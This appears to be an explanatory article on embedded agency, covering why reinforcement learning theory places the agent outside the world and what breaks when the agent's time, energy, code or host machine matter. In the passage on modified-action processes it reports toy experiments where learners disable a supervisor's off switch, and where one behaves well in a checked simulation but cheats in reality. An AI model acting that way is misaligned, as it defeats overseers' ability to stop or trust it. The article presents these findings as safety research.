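# Embedded agency and naturalistic decision-making: what standard reinforcement learning leaves out when an agent runs inside the world it models

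## What does reinforcement learning assume about where the agent is?

Embedded agency is the study of decision-makers that are part of the world they act on. It grew out of a criticism of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The standard theory places the agent outside the world it learns about. A real agent is a process on a physical machine, so anything that happens to the machine can affect the agent.

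The usual description of a learning problem does not cover events that stop the learning program itself. For example, a program might learn to operate the computer on which it runs. It reads the screen, issues commands and receives a point whenever it completes a task, such as repairing a broken configuration file. One of its available commands causes a kernel panic. The kernel is the core of an operating system and allocates memory and processor time to other programs. In a panic, it deliberately halts the whole machine after an error from which it cannot safely recover. On many Unix systems, ending init, the first ordinary process the kernel starts, is enough to cause one. The machine then either restarts itself or waits for someone to restart it. The learning program stops along with every other process, so it receives no point, no penalty and no next screen.

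### The agent-environment interface

In that description, time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives the current state $S_t$ and selects an action $A_t$. One step later the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The interaction leaves a record:

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent and environment affect each other only through a fixed channel, called the agent-environment interface. The agent sends actions through this channel and receives states and rewards.

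A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards and one function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. For every state and action, the probabilities of all possible pairs of next state and reward sum to 1, which assumes that some next state and some reward will arrive whatever the agent does.

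The program at the computer sees a screen but not the full contents of memory, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a hidden state $X_t$, and the agent receives only an observation $O_t$ that depends on it. The agent must act on its history, $A_0, O_1, A_1, O_2, \dots, O_t$, or on some summary of it. One exact summary is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the agent is certain that it will observe something next, even when it is very unsure what.

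The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, written $\pi(a \mid h)$. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy.

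Many tasks divide into episodes, which are single runs of interaction that end in a terminal state, after which the next run starts afresh. Mathematically, a terminal state leads only to itself and yields zero reward from then on. The end of an episode is therefore an event inside the model, and the agent keeps what it learned from it. For example, if a robot that collects empty cans runs its battery flat, it receives a reward of −3 and someone carries it back to the charger. It then continues with its policy and memory intact, so it can learn from the failure.

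Learning takes place in a training loop, the running process that collects episodes, scores them and updates the policy. A basic update, for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, (G_t - b) \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid h_t, \theta).$$

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The step size $\alpha$ is small. The baseline $b$ is a reference score, such as the average return so far, and the update makes an action more likely if its return exceeds $b$ and less likely if it falls short. Because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make individual updates much less erratic. The formula uses $G_t$, so the loop can apply it only after the episode has finished and the rewards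 are recorded. The mathematics does not specify whether the loop runs on the agent's own computer or on another one.

By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, sensors and battery are therefore part of the environment, even though they are also part of the robot, and so is the calculation of the reward. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, since an agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, as people do with a Rubik's cube. The agent is only the part that chooses and learns, and the theory does not specify what hardware carries this out.

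AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is the ideal version of this picture. It is a learner with unlimited computing power that starts out assuming only that some program generates its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

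The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$, and it is a candidate for the true environment if, given the agent's actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI plans the best action at each of its turns and takes a weighted average over the observations and rewards that might follow. Every candidate environment is a program, but no computer can run AIXI's calculation, so none of the candidates contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because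 its actions respond to what it observes but nothing in the environment overwrites its policy.

### What the interface takes for granted

Four assumptions come with this picture.

- The agent always exists to receive the next observation. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, two AI theorists, put this bluntly: the agent of the traditional framework is "immortal", as Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, have it, and its resources are independent of the environment's.
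- The agent's rule changes only through its own learning. No virus edits it and no faulty memory chip corrupts it. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, removed this assumption by letting the environment alter the agent's sensors, actuators and learning function, and built several toy problems on which standard methods fail to converge.
- Thinking costs nothing. The world stands still between an observation and the action that answers it, however long the calculation takes. Stuart Russell's theory of bounded optimality, from 1995, dropped this assumption: the policy runs on a given machine for a fixed slice of time at each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and a default action goes out if it has produced nothing. His agent still sits outside its environment.
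- Only the chosen action affects the world. The function $p$ has a slot for the action and none for the heat the processor gives off, the memory the agent occupies or the text of its code.

The last assumption matters when the environment contains the agent's code and can respond to it. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is then an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The agent can't do better by choosing different actions, because the reward depends on its code, not its actions. So no learner can match every other learner in all environments, even in the long run. Such an environment is contrived, but milder cases are ordinary. For example, a computer that kills whichever process uses the most memory also responds to something other than the process's chosen outputs.

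The second assumption also covers memory. AIXI and related agents keep a perfect record of everything they have done and observed. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that when the environment can alter that record, only truly random behaviour is optimal in some environments. In the dualistic setting, a deterministic agent such as AIXI can always be optimal, so alterable memory changes what kind of policy is best as well as adding a new source of error.

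The interface can still be a reasonable simplification. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the framework is very useful in practice precisely because it avoids complications of real life. He considered it safe to use as long as the skull and brain, or the robot's equivalents, never break, age or are affected by drugs, heat or magnetic fields. He added that even a dualistic agent can predict the loss of its body, since arms and cameras belong to the environment. He thought the matter was probably not very relevant to applied machine learning. That seems right for a robot arm controlled by a computer in the next room. But a program that operates the computer it runs on is also applied machine learning, and it doesn't meet Orseau's condition for safe use, because its commands can reach the memory that holds its policy.

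### Alexei and Emmy

A dualistic agent is modelled as separate from its environment, so that nothing in the environment can change or stop its computation. Many writers call such an agent Cartesian. An embedded agent is part of its environment, and the environment computes it. *Cartesian agent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the usual formal model of a Cartesian agent as a pair of Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment, that pass messages to each other. It contrasts this with a human being, who is made of the same kind of atoms as their surroundings. A companion article, *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives an example of what the two-machine model leaves out: a psychedelic mushroom alters the computations by which the eater thinks, as well as causing unusual sensations.

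Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, explain the difference through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and returns pixels. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can hurt him, and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

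Emmy is a robot, and she lives in the world she is trying to improve. There is no function into which she can feed one action after another to compare the results, because the action she ends up taking is itself a fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant find four complications in her position:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.
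- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and must somehow make sure that the changes help and leave her goals intact.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can break, be altered or work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the four are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her. A copy that runs the same code will make the same choice, so it becomes unclear where her output channel ends. Copies are a problem for AIXI too. Its hypotheses cover a very broad class of computable environments, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside that class, so the true world is not among the hypotheses the agent considers.

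The program running on the computer it operates is in Emmy's position in every respect. The files it can edit may include its own code, and the computer contains far more than the program could model in detail.

### Who raised the matter

The argument began informally in online discussions during the 2000s, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used it to criticize AIXI. Orseau and Ring brought it into the technical literature with a 2011 paper on self-modification and mortality and the two 2012 papers. One of the 2012 papers gave what they describe as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment.

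In 2013 and 2014 Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, wrote a series of introductory posts because the introductory arguments were still "scattered about in blog comments, private e-mails, wiki pages", as the discussion under *Solomonoff Cartesianism* put it. The series includes *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about whether an ideal learner would see any harm in dropping an anvil on its own head. Bensinger used the term naturalized induction for the question of how a system should form beliefs if it is a physical process like any other. Naturalistic decision-making here means choosing with a model of the world in which the chooser is one more physical process. Psychologists use the same phrase for the unrelated study of expert judgement. Readers disagreed at once about how much of Bensinger's subject was new. One thought that updateless decision theory, an existing proposal, had already solved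 the problem, and others replied that it solved one part at most.

Soares then separated the problem of inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent from the problem of achieving goals in that universe, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Demski and Garrabrant gave the subject its present name and standard exposition in illustrated posts in 2018 and in the survey a year later. It remains a loose collection of problems, and Pace and Noosphere89 describe it as "not a fully formalized research agenda" in *Embedded Agency*, the Alignment Forum's wiki entry.

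The program that can crash its own computer raises three questions. How does an agent's own state, including its memory, its hardware and the time it spends thinking, affect what it should choose and what it does choose? If an agent's destruction may also erase the data about it, what does a learner come to believe without that data? Does an agent inside its world need a new theory of decision and learning, or is ordinary reinforcement learning enough once someone describes the environment properly and keeps the records somewhere safe?

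## How can an agent's own computation and body matter to its decisions?

When a program operates the computer it runs on, making a decision is also a physical event that takes time, draws power, warms a chip and fills memory. Other processes can rewrite the program's files or change its commands before they take effect. Any of these can affect which choice is best, and some can affect which choice the program makes.

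### Thinking takes time

Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the agent thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the agent thinks. The agent crosses a busy road, steers a growing snake towards apples that soon vanish, or cooks with a partner who doesn't wait. To keep the results independent of hardware, they measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The game advanced after a fixed number of tokens and used a default action if the model had not chosen one.

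A planning agent, which could reason across many steps of the game, scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. In one game of Snake, the board changed while the agent was planning, and it hit a wall by following the outdated plan. A reactive agent, which had to answer within every step, coped with the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The best design ran two models in parallel. One planned without interruption, while the other acted on the latest observation and could read the unfinished plan. This design scored 0.58 at the fastest pace and 0.50 at the hardest level.

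The models were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are now old. A faster model could keep up with a faster game, but it would face the same conflict if the game were fast enough.

### Energy and memory

On a battery-powered robot, the computer and the motors draw power from the same battery. Chavan, Joshi and Brocanelli (2025), in *Rethinking Energy Management for Autonomous Ground Robots on a Budget*, measured the power use of both on a wheeled robot. With its top speed set to 0.4 metres per second, raising the processor's frequency from 1.11 to 2.26 gigahertz increased the robot's total power consumption by about 56%. But at the lower frequency the robot reacted slowly. With a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, it took 1.16 seconds to turn sensor readings into a new speed command. It could travel 2.79 metres in that time and hit anything that stepped into its path within that distance.

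Chavan and colleagues therefore wrote a controller that sets processor frequency and top speed together, based on the energy and distance remaining. It also limits how far the robot may travel before it can react. In real-world tests, the robot travelled up to 17% faster than under a controller that minimized energy per metre, and it used 95% of its energy budget.

In *Balancing Actuation and Computing Energy in Motion Planning*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2020) considered machines, such as insect-sized flyers and high-endurance blimps, that can use as much energy planning a path as following it. Their planner keeps improving a path until it estimates that more computing would use more energy than a better path could save. They tested it on ten floor plans of university buildings. In one representative experiment, where a second of computing used as much energy as a metre of movement, it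 beat the average result of planning with maximum computing resources 90.6% of the time.

For most robots, movement affects energy use more than computation does. The review *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) found that smoother driving, with less acceleration, steering and stopping, saved the most energy, although heavy computing could reduce those savings.

An agent's memory can make extra information a burden. In a grid-world experiment by Miles, an agent consistently turned down a camera that would have let it see several cells in every direction. The agent kept a table with an entry for each situation it could perceive, and the camera added so many situations that the agent could not fill in the table during the trial period.

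### Heat and load

Almost all the energy a processor uses becomes heat. *Efficient Computing For Low-Energy Robotics* (Sze, 2020) gives a 2018 figure of about 2,500 watts for the computers in prototype self-driving cars, some of which needed water-cooling. A processor that overheats usually slows down, so an agent that computes heavily now may compute more slowly a minute later.

A server's load can change a language model's answer as well as its speed. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, although the model's input for one request never includes the others. The batch's size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and because computers round after each addition, a different grouping can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which word the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference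 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same prompt can therefore produce different outputs when other people's requests share the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that traced the effect, considers varying load the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Altered code and altered actions

The world can also change an agent directly, as when a virus edits its program. Even if the program remains intact, the action carried out may differ from the one it chose. For example, a worn motor may turn less than the controller commanded, or a supervisor may take the wheel of a self-driving car. Engineers sometimes cause a similar mismatch on purpose by compressing a policy to fit a small chip, which occasionally changes the action it chooses.

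### How long should a robot plan?

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel across a building before a deadline. It stands still while it plans. It uses 20 joules per second whether it is planning or moving, and it moves at one metre per second. With more planning, it finds a route that is shorter, safer or both.

| Planning time | Route | Chance the parcel arrives intact | Total time | Total energy |
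|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 70% | 60 s | 1,200 J |
| 10 s | 45 m | 80% | 55 s | 1,100 J |
| 30 s | 40 m | 90% | 70 s | 1,400 J |
| 60 s | 40 m | 95% | 100 s | 2,000 J |

The robot should plan for one minute if it has 2,500 joules in its battery and two minutes until the deadline. It should plan for 30 seconds if the deadline is 75 seconds away with the same charge, or if it has two minutes but only 1,500 joules.

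With 1,150 joules, the robot can deliver the parcel only if it plans for ten seconds. If it sets off at once, it takes the long route and runs out of energy just before the end. If it plans for 30 seconds, it uses 600 joules before it moves and stops after 27.5 metres of a 40-metre route. The stopping rule of Sudhakar and colleagues would also choose ten seconds, because the next twenty would use 400 joules and save only 100.

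The building, the parcel and the destination are the same in every case, but how much the agent should think depends on its battery charge and the time available. Working out how much to think also takes some thought.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell's theory of bounded optimality deals with that regress by changing what the designer optimizes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares it with three older standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do in a hard problem. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it began, but a chess program that works this way might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Under the third standard, an agent chooses the best computation to perform before each action, but making that choice may be harder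 than solving the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program gives the best results on a given machine:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when program $l$ runs on $M$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. $V$ therefore accounts for delays. A chess program that searches every game to its end picks perfect moves but scores badly because it loses on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected tournament result, even if nobody knows which.

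Russell and Subramanian could find the best program exactly in simple cases. Their agent has several decision procedures, each with a running time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, the expected reward of the action it recommends. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second reduces the reward by a fixed amount $c$, it runs the procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. If the parcel is worth 100 points and we ignore the battery, the robot should plan for 30 seconds when each second of planning takes away 0.3 points, but for only ten when it takes away 0.8.

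When a deadline is uncertain, an agent can do better by running several procedures in sequence than by running only the best one. Suppose three procedures have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running only the best procedure gives an expected quality of 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish. Running all three from fastest to slowest, and using the best result so far when time runs out, gives 0.25.

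The theory accounts for the resources that thinking uses, but it assumes the machine is fixed, so it cannot represent a robot whose processor slows down when the battery runs low.

### Putting the agent inside the environment

Orseau and Ring removed the fixed machine in two stages. In the first, the agent is "space-embedded", meaning its code and memory are stored in the environment. At each step the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, which may be different. Unlike AIXI, which cannot make predictions about its own code, such an agent can in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code. However, an ideal computer outside the world still performs the space-embedded agent's calculations, instantly and without limit.

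The second stage removes that computer as well. The environment now computes the agent, as it computes everything else. The best "space-time-embedded" agent is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is everything in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, both code and memory. The distribution $\rho$ is the best available description of how the world develops, and it gives the probability of each $\pi_t$ given the earlier ones. The function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The starting program $\pi_1$ can be at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long.

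The equation has no separate term for actions. The programmers make the only real choice when they choose the starting program, and the world determines what happens after that. The equation also has no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 for each step the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Small moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders to do so. Over time the agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear.

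The definition also avoids a self-reference problem. An embedded agent's calculations slightly change its surroundings, so an agent that predicts the effects of its actions would also have to predict the effects of making those predictions. Orseau and Ring score each candidate program by what happens when the world runs it, whether or not the program reasons about itself.

This makes the definition very general but not much help in building anything, since nobody can write down $\rho$ for the actual universe. Orseau and Ring also concede that their framework might count as a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations, which makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

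### What ordinary learners do when something changes their actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds one function to a Markov decision process. The function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this probability equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. In the paper's "modified-action" process, the function can represent the effect of a broken motor, a safety filter or a supervisor, and it can depend on the whole policy.

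Two well-known algorithms respond differently to such changes. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning updates an entry after each step by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Q-learning's update takes the maximum over actions in the next state $s'$, as if the agent will be able to carry out the best one. Langlois and Everitt proved that if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, it converges on the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions. Modifying the agent's actions may prevent it from trying them all, and then this convergence is no longer guaranteed.

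The other algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy and ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. It accounts for future modifications but ignores any modification of the present action, and sometimes it has no stable solution to converge on. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, account for everything that affects total reward.

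The experiments in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* include a small world with a bottle of whisky on the way to a goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replace the agent's own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they valued the rest of the journey as if their chosen moves would always be carried out. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. In a second world, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, but empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it, so an algorithm that learns to protect itself from damage can also learn, by the same means, to protect itself from supervision.

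In a third world, the agent could do a job in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could work properly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Cheating in reality earned 3 points, but a supervisor first checked what the policy would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborted the real job and the agent lost 3 points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa cheated in both places and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa settled on working in the simulation and cheated there for 1 point. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality.

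A designer can sometimes get both safe results by recording the action the agent intended and treating the change to that action as part of how the world responds. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends solely on the state and what the policy does in that state. The supervisor's check depends on what the policy would do in another state, so no ordinary transition function can represent it.

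### When the environment changes the learner

In that work, modifications affect actions but not the learning process. Miles studies environments that can alter the learner itself, and models an agent as a "brain" (a learning algorithm and its data) with a set of actions and a set of sensors.

Miles made the whisky's effect permanent, so one sip raised the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that are random, to 90% from then on. Q-learning did badly, as expected. When Miles added coffee, which restored the rate to 5%, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and then avoid the whisky. It could recover because the whisky had left its table of values intact. He then added soap, which erased the table. Q-learning never learned to avoid the soap, because anything it learned about the soap would have been stored in that table.

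His proposed remedy is called just-copy-it. When the agent notices a square that would modify it, it creates a limited copy of itself, lets the copy take the modification, and compares the copy's average reward with its own earlier average. The agent accepts the modification only if the copy did better.

Miles also tested the method on a simulated file system. The agent earned reward by sorting files, and it could run three unfamiliar programs. One gave it a better sorting method, one removed its ability to sort, and one wiped its table. The copying agent ran the useful program and avoided the other two. A Q-learning agent that could run programs eventually ran both harmful ones and earned nothing, doing worse than one that couldn't run programs.

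Miles helped the copying agent a good deal by giving it sensors that show in advance which squares or files would modify it. In one run the copy drank the whisky and happened to do well, so the original drank it too. The method would also fail against harm that appears only after the trial ends, or against a soap that wiped every agent's memory at once. Even in this model, nothing in the world can tamper with the channel that delivers the reward.

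### When is an embedded agent still an ordinary agent?

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which an agent inside a larger computation is mathematically the same as a standard reinforcement learner. Its example of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, but large patterns of cells can carry out any computation, including an agent's.

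Let $\Theta$ be the cells that hold the agent's internal state, $X$ its input cells and $Y$ its output cells. Let $b^k(\Theta)$ be the cells outside $\Theta$ that can affect it over the next $k$ steps. The condition is that, for some $k$,

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

In words, the input is the only thing outside the agent that can affect its internal state during that time.

The proof is short. If the condition holds, the agent's internal state $k$ steps from now depends only on its present internal state $\theta$ and its input $x$, so we can write it as $\theta' = u(x;\theta)$. The output is also a function of these two, $y = \pi(x;\theta)$. For the agent, the rest of the grid is the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process, with $x$ as the observation and $y$ as the action. The agent is then a policy with memory, and the standard interface describes it exactly.

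This is a strict condition. If the agent is a bare block of ten by ten cells in the Game of Life, 44 surrounding cells can affect it within one step, and 300 can within five steps, three times as many as the agent has. The condition can hold for a small input only if something blocks all the other influences. A skull does this for a brain, and an operating system does it for a program by stopping other programs from writing to its memory.

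The condition is sufficient, but Lewandowski and colleagues do not prove that every agent that violates it is beyond the standard theory. Sometimes a designer can make it hold by describing the state, the input or the actions more fully. Applied to the ways in which computation and body matter, it gives this division:

| What matters | What to add to the description | When the interface still breaks |
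|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock, and "keep thinking" as an action | Outside events change the speed of the agent's processor |
| Energy and memory | Battery charge and free memory | A shortage stops the computation or cuts it short |
| Heat and load | Temperature and the number of other requests | Heat corrupts memory, or load changes the arithmetic |
| Altered actions | The intended action, and any damage | The alteration depends on what the policy would do elsewhere |
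| Altered code or memory | Nothing is enough in general | The change reaches the agent without passing through its input |

The middle column covers many practical cases. The parcel robot's thinking affects the world, and its sensors detect the effect. Including its charge and the time left in its observation is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to train it to choose how long to plan.

Engineers can also repair a broken interface instead of modelling the break. LMSYS did this for load by using arithmetic that gives the same result for any batch size. Giving a program its own processor can do the same for speed.

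Altered code is harder to handle. Adding the agent's code to the state, as in Miles's model, makes the whole system a Markov process again, but this helps an outside observer predict the system and doesn't help the agent. The standard theory needs a learner that persists from one step to the next and improves, and after the soap there is no such learner. Learning also can't help the one agent that gets no reward in Orseau and Ring's environment, because the reward there depends on the agent's code. An agent's results can also depend on its code when others predict or copy it.

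### An agent smaller than its world

Even an agent that meets the condition has a limit that AIXI lacks. Its internal state occupies a finite number of cells in an unbounded grid, so it has finite capacity and cannot produce some patterns of input and output. Lewandowski and colleagues connect this with the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is always larger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Earlier work imposed the limit by hand, for example by capping the agent's memory, but here it follows from the agent being inside the world, however large the agent becomes.

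To study continual adaptation, they define an agent's "interactivity" as how much shorter the shortest description of its future behaviour becomes when its past behaviour is known. Interactivity is high when the behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent trying to maximize a practical version of the measure does worse if it stops learning.

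The agent in their experiment had no external world. It observed only its own actions, and tried to make them hard for a fixed predictor to predict but easy for one that kept learning. A standard deep network with nonlinear units soon failed at this, while a deep network with only linear units continued to do it. Larger linear networks did better, especially those with more layers.

The result about stopping depends heavily on the agent's goal. The practical measure compares a predictor that keeps learning with one that has stopped, so it falls to zero as soon as learning ends. An agent whose only goal is to deliver parcels in one unchanging building might lose nothing if it stops learning once it has a good policy.

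## Why can a learner not learn from an action that ends its own run?

Miles's agent never learned to avoid the soap because the soap erased the table where the agent would have stored that lesson. An agent can also fail to learn from a kernel panic that leaves everything it has already learned intact on disk, because the learning program stops before it can record what happened.

*Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical learning loop. Its program read Windows help articles and carried out the instructions by clicking and typing. The table shows what happens when such a loop runs on the same machine it controls, first after a harmless command and then after one that causes a kernel panic.

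| Step in the loop | Harmless command | Fatal command |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a probability for each action | Works normally | Works normally |
| Pick an action according to those probabilities | Picks "open settings" | Picks the fatal command |
| Carry out the action | A settings window opens | The kernel halts every process, including the loop |
| Observe the next state | A new screen | Nothing |
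| Finish the episode and compute its reward | A score | Nothing |
| Update the policy | The parameters change | The parameters stay as they were |

The last step, like the basic update described earlier, needs a finished episode and its score. The panic leaves neither, so the loop never reaches that step. Any useful commands from earlier in the episode also go unrewarded, because the record of them was in the halted machine's memory.

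A missing reward leaves the probability of the fatal command unchanged, whereas a recorded reward of zero would lower it in a loop with a baseline of 0.5.

Q-learning has the same difficulty, since it needs a reward and a next state to update an entry in its table. The entry for the fatal command therefore keeps its initial value. Designers often set initial values high to encourage exploration. Suppose every entry starts at 10 and ordinary commands turn out to be worth about 3. Their entries fall as the agent tries them, but the entry for the fatal command stays at 10. If the table is kept on disk, the agent will choose that command again after every restart. If every entry had started at 0, the agent would choose the fatal command only when exploring.

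### The program that shut down its own computer

S.R.K. Branavan's research seems to have produced a real case of this. Edward Benson, who shared an office with Branavan when both were PhD students at MIT, recalled it in *The Case of the Murderous AI*, published in the hacker magazine *2600* in spring 2018.

As Benson tells it, Branavan had taught programs to play video games with the help of strategy guides. He then gave them control of a whole computer and IT manuals to read. Before going home, he would fill his computer with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one, called the host. The programs spent the night reading manuals, attempting the tasks and checking whether they had succeeded.

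On some mornings Branavan found the host switched off. He suspected the cleaners, or a colleague trying to save electricity, and ruled them out by leaving a note on the machine. He found no bug, and his logs showed no trace of a crash. Then one day he saw the mouse pointer on one of his monitors move to the Start button, select Shut Down and confirm. That monitor showed the host itself, so the shutdown stopped all the virtual machines too.

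Branavan could learn from the shutdown because he was outside the computer, and he solved the problem with one line of code that prevented the program from confirming a shutdown. Benson explains the behaviour by imagining that the program's estimated scores were 20 for opening the printer folder, 10 for copying a file, 0 for shaking the mouse and "a big question mark" for shutting down. The program could not learn from shutting down because it received no penalty, and even a small one would have taught it something. Benson instead writes that the penalty is so high that nobody can learn from such an action.

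The 2009 paper confirms the general setting but doesn't mention any shutdowns. Branavan and colleagues trained their program on 70 help articles for Windows 2000, which they ran in a virtual machine so they could quickly save and restore its state. On new articles, the program got 65% of actions right and completed 37.5% of articles without an error. It calculated the probability of each action from 4,438 features, such as whether a button was in the foreground or had a label resembling a word in the instructions, instead of keeping a separate score for each action. Shutdown would therefore have had a definite probability, based partly on what the program had learned about other clicks.

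The published design should also have handled a shutdown inside the virtual machine. An episode received a reward of −1 if no word in the next instruction matched anything on the screen, and a machine that is off displays nothing to match. For Benson's story to be true, the clicks must have reached the host, and neither he nor the paper explains how they did. He may be describing a different version of the program.

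Forbidding an action works if the designer knows which action to forbid, but a program with a command line can stop itself in many ways. For example, a coding agent that ends every process called "node" will also end itself if its own editor runs on Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript.

### How long until a shutdown?

Suppose a program makes one move in ten at random, choosing evenly among twenty commands, and one of them shuts down its machine. Exploration alone gives shutdown a probability of 0.1/20 = 0.005 at each step. The chance of 1,000 steps without a shutdown is

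$$0.995^{1000} \approx 0.0067$$

or about 0.7%. By step 139, a shutdown is more likely than not. If sixteen copies of the program share a host that any of them can shut down, each copy needs to take only nine steps to reach that point.

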